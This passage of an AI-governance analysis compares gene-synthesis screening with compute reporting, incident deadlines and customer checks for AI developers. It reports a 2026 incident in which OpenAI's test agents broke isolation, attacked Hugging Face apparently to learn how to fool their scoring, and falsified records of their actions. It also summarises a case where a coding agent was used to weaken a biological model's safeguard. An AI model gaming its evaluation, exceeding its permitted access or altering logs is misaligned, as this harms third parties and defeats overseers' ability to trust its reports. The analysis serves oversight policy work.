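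| California's incident reports | A critical safety incident | Developer | What happened | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | State officials, protected whistleblowers | Fines for large developers that fail to report |
| Gene synthesis screening | A flagged order of 50 or more nucleotides | Screener and seller | The order and the customer | NIST has yet to decide | Authorities such as the FBI | NIST's test orders | Refusal, police investigation |
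| Cloud providers' reports, proposed | Computing power supplied to a customer | Cloud provider | Total FLOP for each customer | Twice a year | BIS or accredited auditors | Billing and usage records | Enforcement of limits on restricted customers |
| Tips to the EU's AI Office | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Someone who learned of it through work | Whatever that person knows | Any time | AI Office | The Office's own inquiries | The same powers as after a notice |
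| Audited accounts, proposed | All use of a company's chips | Developer | Share of computing for each purpose | Perhaps every two weeks | Auditor, regulator or public | Job logs, sampled projects | Enforcement of a cap, if there is one |

### Who the authority is looking for

Gene synthesis companies look for a rare malicious buyer among many honest ones. They do not know most of their customers until they check them, and the FBI may never have heard of a buyer they report. The largest training runs, by contrast, come from a few well-known companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected international oversight to focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". If Amazon told the American government that Anthropic was renting a huge number of chips, officials would learn very little about the customer. They would need to ask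 Anthropic or its staff what the model could do and how well the company guarded it.

An authority can question each company directly because there are so few to watch. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, and Epoch AI's list has twelve developers above the European threshold, which would give each developer three officials. The FBI could never question everyone who buys DNA. Searching for hidden training sites is more like gene screening, because the sites would be rare among thousands of other buildings and most alarms would be false.

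A DNA seller is also usually independent of its customer, and reporting one puts an order of perhaps $70 to $210 at risk. A cloud provider that reported the customer in the worked example would risk about $25 million, more than 100,000 times as much, and it might also own part of the customer. A universal duty to report would remove some of the pressure not to report, since the customer could not avoid a report by switching providers, but a provider that owned part of the customer would still have a financial interest in it.

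DNA sellers that skip screening mostly do so because screening doesn't benefit them. IFP says it has a small cost and "near-zero perceived private benefit" for them, partly because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA back to the company that made it. A legal requirement to screen would largely solve this. An AI developer has more to lose by reporting its own training run or accident, because the report may reveal its plans, bring extra duties or help people who are suing it. The developer would still have these reasons to leave things out if the law required a report.

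Reports from developers therefore need more outside checking than reports from DNA sellers, but they may get less. NIST is due to test DNA sellers with realistic orders, whereas the European Commission seems so far to have relied on asking developers questions.

Customer checks are weak against governments in both fields. A state laboratory can make its own DNA, and a state that trains a model in its own data centre has no seller to report it. If the state's own police receive the reports, they are unlikely to act on one about a government project.

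### What a check can recognise

A dangerous DNA sequence has the same letters whoever orders it, so officials can put it on a list. IFP counts only about 1,400 viruses, bacteria and fungi known to cause human disease, and a small fraction of these threaten public health, farming or national security. A seller can compare an order with the list and decline to ship it if it matches.

Nobody could write such a list for training runs. The computation in the worked example could produce a model that is mainly good at translation or one that is very good at breaking into computers, and the cloud provider's bill would be the same. Belfield points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Unlike an order for part of the smallpox virus, then, a run that crosses a compute threshold is a reason to ask questions but not yet a reason to stop.

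AI can also cause harm in ways that have little to do with the customer. A criminal may misuse a model that a respectable company trained, a thief may steal it, or the model may do something harmful that nobody asked it to do.

This last kind of harm occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

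A know-your-customer check would not have flagged the attack, because OpenAI was a well-known American company testing its own models and could have answered every question truthfully. Officials could not have predicted the attack from notice of the training run either. But if they had known that a powerful unreleased model was about to undergo hacking tests, they could at least have asked how OpenAI planned to contain it.

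The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These came from the company's models, whereas auditors usually worry that the company itself will falsify its logs. A job log like the one Dean and Larsen propose would have to be stored where the models could not change it.

A run can also fall below every threshold and still matter. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how one of them, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to retrain a public biological model and weaken one of its safeguards. This took a weekend and cost about $760. At the EU study's price for computing, $760 buys about 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

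The improvement was not statistically significant on data the model had not seen in training, and Righetti and colleagues believe the retrained model adds little risk because better models are already public. But a cloud provider would not notice a job of this size among its ordinary business, and a future model with a similar safeguard might be much more dangerous.

### When missing a fifth is tolerable

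IFP's target of 80% coverage makes sense if an attacker risks arrest with every order and cannot tell which DNA sellers screen. A developer planning a secret run faces much less uncertainty. It knows which of its data centres it has declared, and it can probably find out which cloud companies have to file reports.

Baker and colleagues argue that a government that wants to cheat on a treaty will choose the route least likely to expose it, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance on that route. Similarly, a DNA buyer who knew which seller did not check would get through however many other sellers did. IFP rejects this weakest-link argument for DNA, but it assumes that the attacker does not know which seller fails to check, so both positions can be right.

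Coverage by number of companies is also misleading when the companies differ greatly in size. A regulator that received reports from four of the five leading AI developers would have 80% coverage by this count. If the missing company were the largest, the regulator would have no reports on more than a fifth of the five companies' combined computing power.

The world's chips provide a more realistic example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. That share is close to IFP's target for DNA sellers. Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The worked example would need less than 0.5% of those 4.5 million.

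Koopmanschap and Barten also expect detection to become harder as developers learn to produce dangerous models with less computing power. Inspectors can still watch declared sites and track new chips, but hidden sites become smaller and look more like ordinary buildings. They conclude that finding hidden computing power will be the first of these tasks to become infeasible, although the treaty proposals they reviewed focus more on watching known sites.

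A missed DNA order could be far worse than a missed training run, because it could lead to a pandemic. But the buyer would still have to turn the DNA into a working pathogen and release it, and might fail or be discovered. IFP accepts that some risk remains even at 90% coverage and wants other safeguards to deal with it. A developer that completes a secret run has a model it can copy and use at once.

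How much a missed run matters depends on the purpose of the reports. If the European Commission heard about only 80% of the models just above 10^25 FLOP, that would be a respectable start for a register, because it could still test the missing models once they were on sale and fine their developers later. The same coverage would be far too low for a treaty to stop the most advanced training, because a single hidden run could give one government a decisive lead, and others might withdraw merely because they suspected one.

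### What the recipient can do, and how fast

A DNA seller can hold a suspicious order for as long as the investigation takes, because the customer has no DNA until the package arrives. But a training run continues while officials read the notice. In the worked example, the developer completes about 2% of the run every day, so it would complete about two-fifths of the run during a three-week exchange of letters.

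Belfield suggests several ways to make notice more useful. Developers could submit a risk assessment before a large run, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests. Nuclear operators already have to make a similar case that a plant is safe. Regulators could later require approval before training starts, as they do for rocket launches, or decide after independent tests whether a developer may release the model. Requiring approval would give officials the same advantage a DNA seller has, because training could not start until they agreed. It would also cause expensive delays if officials were slow. Neither the American rule proposed in 2024 nor the EU's AI Act requires such approval.

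Belfield also wants governments to let only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This is the closest equivalent to refusing a DNA order. It would have little immediate effect on a company that already owned a million chips, but it would become more effective over time because a developer that could not buy new chips would fall behind.

Monitoring also depends on someone being willing to act on what it finds. Baker and colleagues compare AI verification with nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries comply and responds to apparent violations mainly by referring them to the UN Security Council. If Council members disagree, nothing may happen even when the inspectors have done their job well. A national regulator has more power over a company than the IAEA has over a country, but it may hesitate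 to stop a company that its government considers important to the economy or national defence. Police officers who receive a report about an unknown DNA buyer rarely have that reason to hesitate.

Incident reports can also come late because, as with Anthropic's false police tip, the company may not know that it has anything to report. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack was at its height from 11 to 13 July:

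| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

A 72-hour deadline that began when OpenAI knew it was responsible would have started on 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack. Officials could have heard sooner from Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI identified the cause. None of the schemes in the table requires victims to report. A regulator that received such reports could ask every leading developer to search its logs as soon as an unexplained attack appeared. But better monitoring would help more, and OpenAI has admitted that some early signs could have prompted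 a faster response.

The first explanation may also be wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes OpenAI's early account, in which the agents had been trying to steal the test answers. The independent investigators later concluded that learning how to fool the scoring was the stronger motive. An engineer would fix these two problems differently, since better protection for the answers would not make the scoring harder to fool.

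METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. This suggests two deadlines. Officials need a short report within hours or days so they can warn other possible victims, but they can wait weeks for an explanation of the cause. The outside investigation of the July attack took three people a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, so a thorough inquiry doesn't have to be slow.

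### Where customer checks do help

Computing power is easier to control than DNA in that its supply chain depends on fewer companies. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, whereas only three make the fast memory that leading AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield compares AI chip production with nuclear technology, where each controlled good with both civilian and nuclear uses has between six and 59 makers worldwide. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

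A DNA order shows what the customer wants to make, but a chip order reveals less about the buyer's plans because a chip can do many different jobs over several years. The bottleneck in chip supply is therefore more useful for listing who owns chips than for finding training runs.

Cloud providers can fill some of this gap with records they already keep. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for automatic warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, which would not require access to the customer's data. But a customer refused by one provider can go to another, just as a DNA buyer can.

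Customer checks are most useful for developers the government has never heard of. If a company registered last month wanted to rent 20,000 chips, officials would learn something important from its name, owners and funding source, and they might discover that it belonged to a company under sanctions.

Providers might also detect some misuse of finished models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests looking for unusual inference patterns in tasks that are open to misuse and improve greatly with more computing, such as searching software for flaws. It warns that critics consider customer checks incompatible with privacy and other rules, and that monitoring the content of customers' work on a large scale may not be lawful or affordable. Security companies also search software for flaws, so a provider would still need to know who the customer was and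 why it was searching for them.

The strongest argument for checking customers concerns biological AI tools, which predict or design proteins and genes. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that the companies hosting these tools should rely mainly on checking users instead of content. Software can compare a designed sequence with known pathogens but cannot reliably predict what a new design will do, while the host can at least find out who is requesting it.

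Under their proposal, a researcher would apply through a university, company or other research institution, which would confirm the researcher's identity and purpose and accept responsibility for that person. Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them. The host would still screen the tool's output, but a match would lead to human review instead of automatic refusal. Someone developing an influenza vaccine might well need sequences that resemble viral proteins, whereas someone who claimed to study mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce energy) would have to explain why they needed them. The host would also watch for suspicious patterns over time. A user who broke the rules would lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for such users could lose access for all its staff.

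The comparison with DNA sellers works well here. The host has many users, nearly all honest, and knows little about them in advance. An institution that already supervises a researcher can vouch for them, and the host can withdraw access immediately. But nobody can vouch for OpenAI in a similar way, and a cloud provider cannot easily replace a customer of that size.

Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of banned users, so that someone who lost access to one tool could not move to another. This would make bans more effective, but a mistaken ban could shut an innocent scientist out of the whole field, and Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host. They call banking rules a "proven model", which seems too generous given how few of the banks' reports the police appear to follow up.

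They acknowledge that their scheme cannot cover open models, which people can run on their own machines. They also acknowledge that a government could set up a fake research institution, or a malicious scientist could hold a genuine post. The retraining test by Righetti and colleagues used an open model, so no host could have checked the user. But a person who designs a dangerous sequence still needs someone to make the DNA, which gives a seller another chance to stop them. Attacking computers requires no physical product, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to get past a seller.
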